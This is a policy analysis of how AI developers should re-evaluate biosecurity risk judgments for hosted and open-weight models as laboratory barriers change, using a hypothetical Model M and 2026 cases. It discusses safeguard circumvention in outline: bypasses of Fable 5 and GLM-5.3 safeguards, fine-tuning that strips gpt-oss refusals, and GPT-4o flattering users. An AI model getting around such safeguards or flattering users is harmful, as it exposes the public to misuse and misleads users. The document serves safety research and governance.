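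Responses can also go far beyond the original concern. SecureBio reports that in 2026, after Anthropic released its Fable model, US officials worried that people could get around its safeguards against cyberattacks. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. The officials may have been right to worry, but they had no agreed procedure to follow between noticing a problem and demanding an immediate change in access.

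Intermediate levels are useful if reaching one starts a review. Tying them directly to restrictions would correct the bias towards "not crossed" but create a new bias, and developers would have a reason to set the levels so high that they were rarely reached.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the developer checks its indicators every quarter. As before, there is a 50% chance that the bottleneck will fall within five years, at a constant rate, which makes the chance in any one quarter about 3.4%. The checks detect 80% of real failures and give a false alarm in 5% of quarters when the bottleneck still holds. (The detection and false-alarm rates are invented.)

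In 1,000 such quarters, the bottleneck would be overcome in about 34, and the checks would catch 27 of these. The checks would also raise about 48 false alarms in the other 966 quarters, so only 27 of the 75 alarms, or 36%, would be real.

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| False alarms in 1% of quiet quarters | 74% |
| Median time to failure of 2 years | 59% |
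| Median time to failure of 20 years | 12% |
| Monthly checks with the same detection and false-alarm rates | 16% |

The monthly figure is lower because each check can raise a false alarm, and the bottleneck is less likely to be overcome in a month than in a quarter. Checking more often gives earlier warnings, but the developer needs a lower false-alarm rate to benefit fully.

An alarm should therefore start a review. If the developer withdrew Model M after every alarm, it would be wrong almost two times in three. If the bottleneck held for five years, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Staff who had seen two or three false alarms might stop taking alarms seriously.

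A second check is very informative if it uses separate evidence and has the same error rates as the first. If it also raises an alarm, the chance that the bottleneck has fallen rises from 36% to 90%. If it doesn't, the chance drops to about 11%, which is still above the 5% tolerance the developer chose for its expiry date, so the reviewer shouldn't close the case yet.

The exception is when waiting for the review would be very dangerous. If an alarm has a 36% chance of being real, a temporary restriction makes sense when the harm it would prevent during the review of a real alarm is more than about 1.8 times the harm of restricting the model needlessly. The developer should decide in advance which alarms could be that serious. It could also restrict only the functions most relevant to production, so that most users would notice little change.

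### Combining the indicators

Suppose the developer has five indicators, each with a 50% chance of detecting a failure and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If any one of them can trigger a full review, the developer will detect 97% of failures. But it will also have a false alarm in 23% of quarters without a failure, and only 13% of its alarms will be real. If it requires at least two indicators to trigger a review, it will still detect 81% of failures, false alarms will fall to 2.3% of quarters without a failure, and 56% of alarms will be real.

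These figures assume that the indicators' errors are independent, which is often untrue. A single demonstration by a robotics company could prompt a research paper, several news stories and a new forecast, which a careless reviewer might count as separate signs. If false alarms always came in pairs or more, waiting for two indicators wouldn't remove any of them. The reviewer should trace each sign to its original evidence before counting it.

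Some evidence should trigger a review without support from other indicators. If a good trial finds that 8 in 100 novices succeed, the developer should start a review even if prices and services look unchanged. A single weak sign, such as a cheaper machine, could prompt a few hours of enquiries before any review.

### Barriers that fall together

Separate warning levels for each part of production can miss several small changes that happen at once. Suppose production has three parts, and a novice has a 0.2 chance of completing each one after succeeding at those before it. The chance of completing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The developer sets a warning level of 0.4 for each part, twice the starting value.

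If all three rise to 0.37, none reaches its warning level, but the chance of completing production rises to 0.051. That is more than six times the original figure and just above Model M's action level. To get a warning before this happens, the developer also needs a warning level for the combined estimate. A level of 3 in 100 would be reached when each part rose to about 0.31.

Barriers are especially likely to fall together if one development affects them all. An automated service, for example, could reduce the need for equipment, manual skill and troubleshooting. The change may also start outside biology. The National Academies, in discussing their 2018 report, mentioned automation and nanotechnology among the other fields to watch. A monitoring team should therefore include someone who follows robotics, because biologists alone could miss the early signs.

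### Who could run a shared watch

Much of this monitoring doesn't depend on the model. The price of DNA synthesis and the success rate of novices with only the internet are the same for Model M and its rivals, so developers would duplicate work by collecting them separately. A shared monitoring program could publish the readings, and each developer could compare them with the trigger levels in its own records.

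The National Academies proposed that the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop the if-then strategy together. Government bodies can obtain confidential information from suppliers and intelligence agencies, which a private group usually can't. But they are open to political pressure, and a new administration can change their priorities or close them.

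An independent organisation such as SecureBio could update its readings faster. SecureBio argues for standard tests, so that scores can be compared across models and years. But outside evaluators still depend on companies for access to models, and the companies often decide what the evaluators may test. SecureBio's index covers models, so a shared monitoring system would also have to track trials, prices and laboratory services.

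Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, introduced shorter updates between its yearly editions because significant changes in AI can happen within months or even weeks, as he explains in the October 2025 update. A laboratory watch could similarly publish a full assessment every year, a short reading of the indicators every quarter, and an immediate notice after a major event.

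A public body could sensibly pay for the trials and collect confidential supplier data, while an independent group publishes the quarterly readings. But if every developer relied on one watch, a single mistake could make all their judgments wrong at once. The watch should publish enough of its method for others to check it, and each developer should keep at least one indicator of its own. SecureBio notes that someone would still have to decide who may declare a threshold crossed and what should follow. For Model M, the head of safety already has that authority under the record, so the watch would only need to supply the reading.

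## Re-evaluating a model the developer still serves

When an expiry date passes or a trigger fires, the developer of a hosted model has to get from a laboratory reading to a decision about access. It can do this in five steps:

1. List the models that the change could affect.
2. Decide what to measure again.
3. Re-estimate the risk.
4. Choose a response: keep the model as it is, strengthen its safeguards, limit it to vetted users, or withdraw it.
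5. Record and publish the outcome with a new expiry date.

Suppose the developer of Model M renews its judgment on time in April 2027, and a new trial ends that August. In this trial, 40 of 400 novices complete production with Model M, and 40 of 400 do so without it. A year earlier, 4 of 400 succeeded in each group. The production success rate has risen from 1% to 10%, twice the action level of 5%.

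### Which models to review

Easier production increases the risk from every model that helps with planning, so the list should include older and cheaper models that are still on sale. Suppose the developer also sells an older Model L, which raises planning success from 0.2 to only 0.4, and the newer Model N, which raises it to 0.9. When it approved Model N, it compared it with Model M only on help with production, which was the binding stage at the time. If the stage probabilities multiply, the gains are:

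| Model | Gain when production succeeds 1 time in 100 | Gain when it succeeds 10 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| M | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| N | 0.007 | 0.07 |

Model L is still within the 0.03 limit, and would reach that limit if production success rose to 0.15. Model N is now a bigger problem than Model M. The old comparison didn't show this because it left out planning.

The developer also has to assess its models as a group. Otherwise, if it sold two models as good as Model M, it could argue that neither adds risk because a misuser could use the other. Withdrawing both would still reduce the risk, unless another company's model could replace them.

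A scheduled review could miss all of this. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, calls for a full reassessment of a company's most capable models at least every six months. But it exempts a model if its capabilities, its tendencies and the setting it works in haven't changed since the last report, which is true of Model M. The template also requires a full reassessment when the assumptions behind accepting a risk change, which would catch the problem, but only if someone notices the change.

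The restrictions that the US government placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 show why older models belong on the list. The method that got around Fable 5's safeguards had led the model to find several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model Anthropic then tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own Haiku 4.5 and another company's Kimi K2.7. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the restrictions covered only the two new models, and Anthropic's others stayed available. If the demonstration had been dangerous, people could still have easily produced it with those other models.

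### What to measure again

If only the laboratory barrier has changed, the developer may just need a new calculation. Model M's planning test from September 2026 should still be valid if people use the model in the same way, so the developer can combine the old result with the new production figure in an afternoon.

The old result may no longer hold if people now use the model with different tools. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a target protein by 40%. A test of what people can learn from a chatbot wouldn't measure that ability. If novices can now connect Model M to a laboratory service, the developer has to test the two together, because the model may be helping with production as well as planning.

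Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a newer test that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own, using harmless organisms. The developer could run a similar test on the older models it still serves. A simulation can't show whether the physical work would succeed, so a good score would be a reason to run a physical trial but couldn't replace one.

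The users may also differ from the people in the old test. In 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had evaded its controls while doing biological research that it found worrying. They were "working scientists", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of them intended harm. A result from novices is weak evidence about such users. Suppose a trained biologist has a 0.6 chance of planning successfully without Model M and 0.8 with it, and a 0.5 chance of completing production. The model helps the biologist's planning much less than a novice's, but it raises the biologist's overall chance of success by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, compared with 0.06 for a novice.

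A test can't detect improvement in a model that has already saturated it. If Model M scored 98% on a written test without tools, adding tools could raise the score by at most two points, however much they helped in practice. The developer needs harder questions, preferably ones whose answers aren't public. In one test that Turner describes, a model has to predict 21 results of biological experiments that seven academics hadn't yet published. That is a small number, but the model can't have seen the answers during training.

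Safeguards need their own tests, because a developer can change them without changing the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of one model with different safeguards. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in one misuse test, although previous models had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. SecureBio got access on 26 October, gave preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November. A review that needs only computer-based tests can therefore take less than three weeks, while a new laboratory trial would take months.

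### How the rule decides the result

If the stage probabilities multiply, Model M's gain is now 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, twice the limit. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because the 95% interval for 40 successes in 400 attempts is about 7% to 13%, and even the bottom of that interval gives a gain of 0.04, still above the limit. If the weakest stage determines the gain, it stays at zero until production success passes 0.2.

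One rule therefore requires the developer to restrict Model M, and the other lets the developer continue as before. A developer under commercial pressure would be tempted to switch to the second rule, but Model M's record prevents that because its claim specifies multiplication. The developer could still change the rule if it had new evidence that the other was closer to the truth.

The developer can collect that evidence because the rules differ on how many of the people who can do the production could already plan without Model M. The share is 20% under multiplication and 100% under the weakest-stage rule. To test this, the developer could invite the 40 people who completed production without the model to take a planning test on a harmless task.

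Suppose that, among producers who can't already plan, Model M enables three in four to do so, the same share as among novices in general. The gain is then 0.1 × 0.75 × the share of producers who can't already plan, so it stays within the limit if at least 60% of producers can. With a sample of only 40 people, at least 31 would have to pass for the whole 95% interval to be above 60%. This test would cost far less than another trial and could settle the question that matters most for the decision.

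### Choosing a response

Without that evidence, the developer has to follow the rule in its record and reduce Model M's gain to 0.03. It could do this with a filter that stops half of would-be misusers from getting help with planning. A filter that stopped three in four would reduce the gain to 0.015 and leave some room for production to become even easier.

When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, which is convenient for legitimate users. If the developer of Model M sent blocked requests to Model L, a misuser would still get some help. The filter would then have to stop three in four misusers just to reach the limit, so the developer would do better to refuse the most relevant requests outright.

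A filter can block most harmful requests but stop a much smaller share of misusers, because people can keep trying. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, someone who tries 100 different wordings has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each attempt is independent and nobody closes the account. Anthropic reports that its new filter for Fable 5 blocks one particular technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how often a persistent person would fail.

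Limiting the model to vetted users is a stronger response. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have programmes that vet people before giving them access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a model built for the life sciences. Vetting would keep most novices from using Model M but would let in trained people, who may gain more from it, so the developer would have to keep monitoring their accounts and write a separate record for them.

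A developer can limit access to certain users only if it can tell them apart from the rest. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The developer of Model M should set up user vetting before the need arises, or its only quick option may be to withdraw the model.

Withdrawing the model makes sense if the filters fail or the gain is far over the limit. If production success reached 0.5, for example, a filter would have to stop nine in ten misusers to keep the gain at 0.03.

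Although the two rules lead to different responses, they lead to similar expiry dates. Production success rose tenfold in a year in this example. If it goes on rising at that rate, the results are:

| | Stages multiply | Weakest stage decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model M's gain without new safeguards | 0.06 | 0 |
| Response | Add a filter that stops three in four misusers | Keep the model as it is |
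| Production success at which the gain reaches 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Time until then, from the end of the trial | 3.6 months | 4.3 months |

Two trials are too few to establish a trend, so these dates are rough. Still, a developer's decision to change nothing might become wrong after only about four months. If the developer waited six months for the trial to be published, both dates would have passed.

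### Precedents

Companies have changed the risk rating, safeguards or availability of a released model before. The clearest case is Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July with a new filter. It restored access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only for selected organisations.

The suspension shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly and strengthen it within three weeks. The government stayed involved afterwards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which the US commerce secretary said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks and to notify the government of malicious activity. SecureBio notes that the government kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

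The other two cases concern biology. In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" capability for biological and chemical risks. It described the rating as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. The summary gives no reason for the change.

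Pearl writes in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026) that experts later judged some of ChatGPT's answers to such users "deadly accurate". But an accurate answer isn't enough to make a weapon, and OpenAI might have had evidence that novices would still fail at production. Outsiders can't check whether it did. A public page from OpenAI (2025) about GPT-5 still had the original precautionary wording a year later.

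Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026. Its assessments had found that the model "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, so it had released Fable 5 with broad filters that also caught many harmless questions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, the company spent several weeks rewriting the filters' rules, consulted experts, and tested the new version. In these tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model.

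None of these cases followed a change in laboratory conditions. There may be other, unpublished cases, since the public learned of GPT-5's lower rating from a newspaper. Both biology cases led to less caution, and the only case that led to tighter safeguards was about cyberattacks. The procedure for Model M therefore has no known precedent, and it is hard to predict whether a company would restrict a profitable model because laboratory work had become easier.

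### Publishing the outcome

The new record should list the models reviewed, the old and new estimates, the rule for combining the stages, the response, and the next expiry date. Each result should keep its own date. For Model M, these are August 2027 for production and September 2026 for planning.

If the developer restricts a model, it should publish the conditions for lifting the restriction. For example, Model M could return to full service if the planning test showed that most people who can do the production can already plan. The developer should explain a lower risk rating as fully as a higher one. The lower rating for GPT-5 would have been much easier to judge if OpenAI had published even a sentence on whether its evidence or its standard had changed.

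### If the date passes without a decision

A developer has to choose in advance what happens if nobody finishes the review. The approval can continue until someone objects, or restrictions can apply until someone renews the approval.

Continuing the approval by default avoids needless disruption. If nobody had renewed the judgment on Model M by 1 April 2027, the chance that the bottleneck had fallen would have been about 8%. On that figure alone, restricting the model is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent is more than about 11 times the harm of restricting it needlessly. But the developer loses nothing by delaying the review, so it could easily be late. After another year, the chance that the bottleneck had fallen would be about 20%.

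The main argument for automatic restrictions, the default in Model M's record, is that they give the developer, which can end the delay, a reason to do so. The argument rests on incentives because the passing of a date is weak evidence that anything has changed. The drawback is that the restrictions also affect legitimate users, who can't speed up the review.

A reasonable compromise is to allow one short extension, perhaps of a month, if the developer began the review on time and no trigger has fired. An outside reviewer should decide whether to grant it, so that the developer can't extend its own deadline. If a trigger has fired, there is already evidence of a problem, and the restrictions should start on the expiry date.

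### The costs of looking again

Repeated trials are expensive, even if developers share the cost through a joint laboratory watch. A developer can save money by running only the trials whose results could change its decision. In the example, the planning test with 40 people could change it, but another production trial probably wouldn't, because the whole interval is already over the limit.

Stricter safeguards make a model less useful to legitimate users. Anthropic says the new filter for Fable 5 flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Even after Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unavailable for some drug development. Anthropic proposes giving vetted researchers access to the stronger model. That would help established laboratories most, while students and researchers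 at small institutions might find it harder to prove who they are.

The hardest problem to control is that a developer may renew a judgment without rechecking it. Ho and Berg point out that companies have an incentive to test too little, because finding a risk leads to extra safety work. Automatic restrictions could make this worse by giving the developer a reason to sign off on a renewal quickly. A simple safeguard is to require at least one laboratory measurement taken after the previous judgment, so that nobody can renew it just by changing the date.

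Ho and Berg suggest placing more trust in tests by outside organisations. But those tests have been less frequent, and some didn't name the models they tested, so nobody could use those results to renew a judgment about a particular model. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses. SecureBio also proposes legal protection for developers that submit their models to testing and fix the problems found. This would give developers a reason to look for problems, but the protection should depend on fixing them too.

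## Deciding on open weights, which cannot be recalled

Once the developer of Model M publishes its weights, it can't recall them if the judgment later expires. People who have downloaded the weights can keep using and copying them, regardless of any change to the developer's record.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model people were downloading from the Hugging Face website more than 3 million times a month.

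The developer therefore makes one decision, and it has to cover the whole time that people will find the model worth using.

### The chance over a useful life

Suppose Model M has a useful life of three years and the median time until the bottleneck falls is five years. Under the constant-rate formula used to set the expiry date, the chance that the bottleneck falls within the model's useful life is 1 − exp(−0.139 × 3), or about 34%. The developer tolerated a 5% chance for the hosted version. To keep an open release within 5% over three years, it would have to believe that the median is about 40 years.

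| Useful life | Chance that the bottleneck falls, constant rate | Chance if the rate rises steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | 3% |
| 2 years | 24% | 10% |
| 3 years | 34% | 22% |
| 5 years | 50% | 50% |

A failure would also last longer. With renewals every 4.4 months, the judgment on the hosted model would be false about 2.5% of the time, compared with about 18% of the three years for open weights. If the bottleneck falls during that period, people will keep using Model M for another 1.6 years on average.

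An open model's useful life is hard to estimate. Most users will switch as soon as a better free model appears, perhaps within months, but a misuser might prefer an older model if somebody has already removed its safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the misusers they have in mind before they test a model, using six attributes that include the time horizon. For open weights, the time horizon should cover people who download a model now and make an attempt only when the laboratory work gets easier.

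A developer can avoid relying on the three-year figure by asking whether the release would still be acceptable if the bottleneck had gone. If production succeeded half the time, Model M's gain would be 0.3, ten times the limit of 0.03. But if free models had already raised the chance of planning successfully without Model M from 0.2 to 0.75, the gain would be 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is within the limit. The release would then be acceptable without the bottleneck, as long as production succeeded no more than 60% of the time.

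### If an equal model would appear anyway

A developer may reply that it isn't responsible for most of the 34%. If another company will publish an equally capable open model in four months, Model M adds risk only during those four months. After that, a misuser without Model M would use the other one. The chance that the bottleneck falls within four months is about 4.5%, just inside the tolerance.

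This is a legitimate marginal-risk argument, but it leaves very little room for error. The chance that the bottleneck has fallen passes 5% if the other model takes longer than about 4.4 months, and reaches 6.7% at six months and 9.9% at nine. The laboratory evidence also has to be recent. If the last trial with novices ended three months before the release, the chance is 7.8% by the end of the four months.

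Four months is a realistic figure for some models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. On Epoch AI's combined index, the 2026 gap is about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements give longer gaps. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it and found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't train on private questions, so the longer gap may be more accurate.

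The gap also depends on the skill. In computer security, Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute gave 4 to 7 months in July, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier models. When models had to work out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months. That test may be more relevant than a security test to coaching someone through handwork, but it is still very different from laboratory work. None of these figures measures help with biological production.

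They also measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. That lag is the right figure if Model M is as good as the best closed models. If Model M is only the best open model, the developer needs to know how long a second open developer would take to match it, which could be much shorter or much longer.

The argument can also be circular. If two companies each publish because they expect the other to, both predictions may come true even though neither release was inevitable. Publishing Model M could also bring the rival model forward, since competitors can study and build on the weights. A developer that is confident in its forecast could wait the four months. If the rival model appears, Model M adds almost no risk from then on. If it doesn't, the developer learns that its argument was wrong before relying on it. The drawback is that people go four months without the benefits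 of an open model, which may be considerable.

### Nine acceptable releases

The counterfactual argument can be right about every release and still fail for the series. Suppose nine companies publish equally capable models, one every four months. Each company correctly says that its release brought the capability forward by four months and carried a 4.5% chance that the bottleneck would fall in that time. Over three years, the chance that the bottleneck falls while a model as good as Model M is freely available is 34%, yet every company stayed within the 5% tolerance and nobody was responsible for the total.

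Small improvements can add up in the same way. Suppose twelve successive open models each raise a novice's chance of planning successfully by 0.05, taking it from 0.2 to 0.8 in total. If production then succeeds half the time, each release adds 0.025 to the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is within the limit of 0.03, but together the releases add 0.3.

Developers could prevent this by measuring every release against the tools available on a fixed date. In the example, the second release would already exceed the limit if the developer assessed it at the easier level of production. But a fixed baseline counts help that people already have, and refusing to publish a thirteenth model that is no better than the twelfth wouldn't make anyone safer. A fixed baseline is therefore best for deciding on models that go beyond what is already freely available, because withholding those can still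 keep the total from growing.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is a good example of a developer taking irreversibility seriously. In earlier open releases, developers had often reported how reliably a model refused unsafe requests. In the study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this describes only the published version, which an attacker can change. They tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become.

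They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss further themselves. One part of this training almost eliminated its refusals, and another was meant to make it as capable as possible in biology and computer security. They didn't publish the altered models.

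On OpenAI's own tests, the altered model scored lower on average than the company's closed o3 model. In biology, it scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge and lower on the others, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

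Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered version of gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but on most biology tests at least one of the other models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They hadn't given the other models extra training, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with them.

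The conclusion that gpt-oss added little in August 2025 is about the past, so it can't go out of date. Other open models have improved since that comparison, which is reassuring because gpt-oss now adds less to them. The estimate of the model's own worst case has become less reassuring with time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that better training data or supporting software might make the model more capable, and anyone with the weights can keep trying.

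The comparison with o3 depends partly on how difficult laboratory production is. OpenAI judged gpt-oss by comparing it with o3, which it had already rated, and defined the "High" level by what novices could achieve with help. If production became easier, o3 might meet that definition without any change to the model, and the comparison would no longer support the judgment about gpt-oss. OpenAI tested for the highest capability an attacker could get from gpt-oss, but didn't examine what would follow if laboratory work became much easier. It could have repeated the assessment for several levels of production success.

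Wallace and colleagues expected later models to be a bigger problem. They warned that a series of open releases could bring dangerous capabilities within reach even if no single release was a clear step toward them, so developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They also wrote that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

The best open models have probably come close to that level since then. In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology as a precaution. By June 2026, CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable overall with the later GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models CAISI tested, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. This doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with GLM-5.2, and it isn't a small model. But a developer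 could no longer defend a new release by saying that it was weaker than o3, because that comparison would be little help in judging it against the models of 2026.

### A framework written for open weights

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed attempt to adapt risk management to open weights. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.ai. The framework bases its thresholds on four dimensions, which assessors weigh together. The first three determine exposure, and the fourth limits how much exposure a society can absorb.

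| Dimension | What it covers | Would easier laboratory work count? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | How and where people run the model, including infrastructure and oversight | Possibly, if assessors treat laboratory services as part of the infrastructure |
| Threat source | The people or faults that could cause harm | Only partly, because the framework grades people by their ability to modify models |
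| Enabling capability | What a skilled user could get out of the weights | Not directly, though it could change which capabilities matter most |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand and recover from harm | Partly, because checks on DNA orders count here |

Tse and colleagues go further than most assessments by explicitly stating that a changed environment can alter a model's risk while its capabilities stay the same. They also recommend lower capability thresholds for open models than for hosted ones. One skilled team can remove an open model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which people without that skill can then use. Any record about novices working alone with Model M therefore has to be based on the assumption that they have an altered copy.

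But the framework doesn't clearly instruct developers to look at laboratories again. It calls for repeating the relevant tests after a material change in the training data, training methods, architecture, use of tools, agent capabilities or release mode. A developer might count a model's connection to an automated laboratory as a change in its use of tools, but simpler kits or better teaching videos wouldn't match anything on the list.

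Other provisions cover some of this gap. Tse and colleagues want developers to watch for indirect signs of misuse after release, such as abuse of similar hosted models and altered versions on public websites. They also recommend periodic reviews of whether growing capabilities have changed the right threshold for release. Neither measure would necessarily detect that a laboratory barrier had fallen. Resilience is one of the framework's four dimensions, but it is measured against the risk "at the time of release". Adding one more item, a material change in any physical barrier that the assessment relied on, would fix most of this.

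The framework sorts models into three zones. A green model poses broadly acceptable risk even if people modify it, and the developer can publish the weights. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release. A red model stays unpublished until the developer has re-evaluated it. Model M would probably be green while production succeeds 1% of the time and red when it succeeds 50% of the time. The developer should therefore choose a zone for the conditions plausible over the model's useful life. A 34% chance of leaving the green zone is a good reason to treat Model M as yellow from the start.

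A related weakness is that Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for models well below the closed frontier. This keeps costs down for small developers, and such models usually add little marginal risk. But the frontier moves, and a model well below it in 2028 could be much more capable than gpt-oss. If production had become easy by then, being well below the frontier wouldn't show that the model was safe.

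### What the GLM-5.3 delay achieved

Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Selected security partners got access first, while Z.ai tested and strengthened its controls. It then published the weights under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest models for security work.

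The delay set a useful precedent. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay an open release before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Each fix protects everyone who installs it, so even a short head start on fixing flaws can have a lasting benefit.

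However, it didn't make the published model hard to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its weights closed, so an independent replication would help. But people can remove the safeguards anyway, because the weights are public.

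Two weeks would achieve very little for a production bottleneck, because the chance that Model M's bottleneck fails in that time is about 0.5% and the developer would almost certainly learn nothing new. A year of hosting would be more useful, because the developer could recheck the laboratory evidence and publish the weights when the model had only two years of useful life left. The chance of failure over those two years would still be 24%. The greater benefit of the delay might be that equally capable open models would have appeared by then, reducing the marginal risk.

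### What openness is worth

The 34% is the chance of losing a barrier, not the chance of an attack. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters thought that a large rise in novices' success would increase the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%. If that increase applied every year and were due entirely to Model M, the release would add about 0.2 percentage points, or 1 chance in 450, to the risk of such an outbreak over the model's useful life. One model would probably account for only part of the increase. The harm could be enormous, but the added risk is small enough that large benefits could reasonably affect the decision.

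Some of those benefits come from safety research. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier, and some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights. Tse and colleagues add that researchers can check a developer's claims and adapt a model to languages that commercial developers neglect. People can also run an open-weight model without a reliable internet connection, or where sensitive data has to stay on site. For a small hospital or a biology laboratory in a poor country, a hosted model may not be a good substitute.

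Openness can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. The article also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Defence against biological weapons is probably slower still, since it depends on physical things such as vaccines and screening equipment. The defensive argument is therefore weaker for Model M than for a cybersecurity model, while the arguments from research and access are about as strong for both.

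A developer can keep some of these benefits without publishing the weights, for example by giving vetted researchers full access. That would do much less for people who need to run the model themselves.

### What a re-evaluation can still change

Suppose the developer published Model M in September 2026, and a trial a year later finds that 10 in 100 novices complete production. The gain is 0.06, twice the limit. Under the framework, a published model that moves into the red zone calls for "ecosystem-level responses", because nobody can reverse the release. The four main responses differ a lot in what they can achieve.

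The developer can immediately warn suppliers of DNA and laboratory services, health authorities, and the developers of similar hosted models that an altered version of Model M now poses a greater risk. A warning is useful only if the recipients can act on it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. GLM-5.3 could not be recalled, but the finding gave software makers a reason to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. The developer of Model M should similarly tell recipients which kind of check needs to improve, and share any sensitive details only with those who need them.

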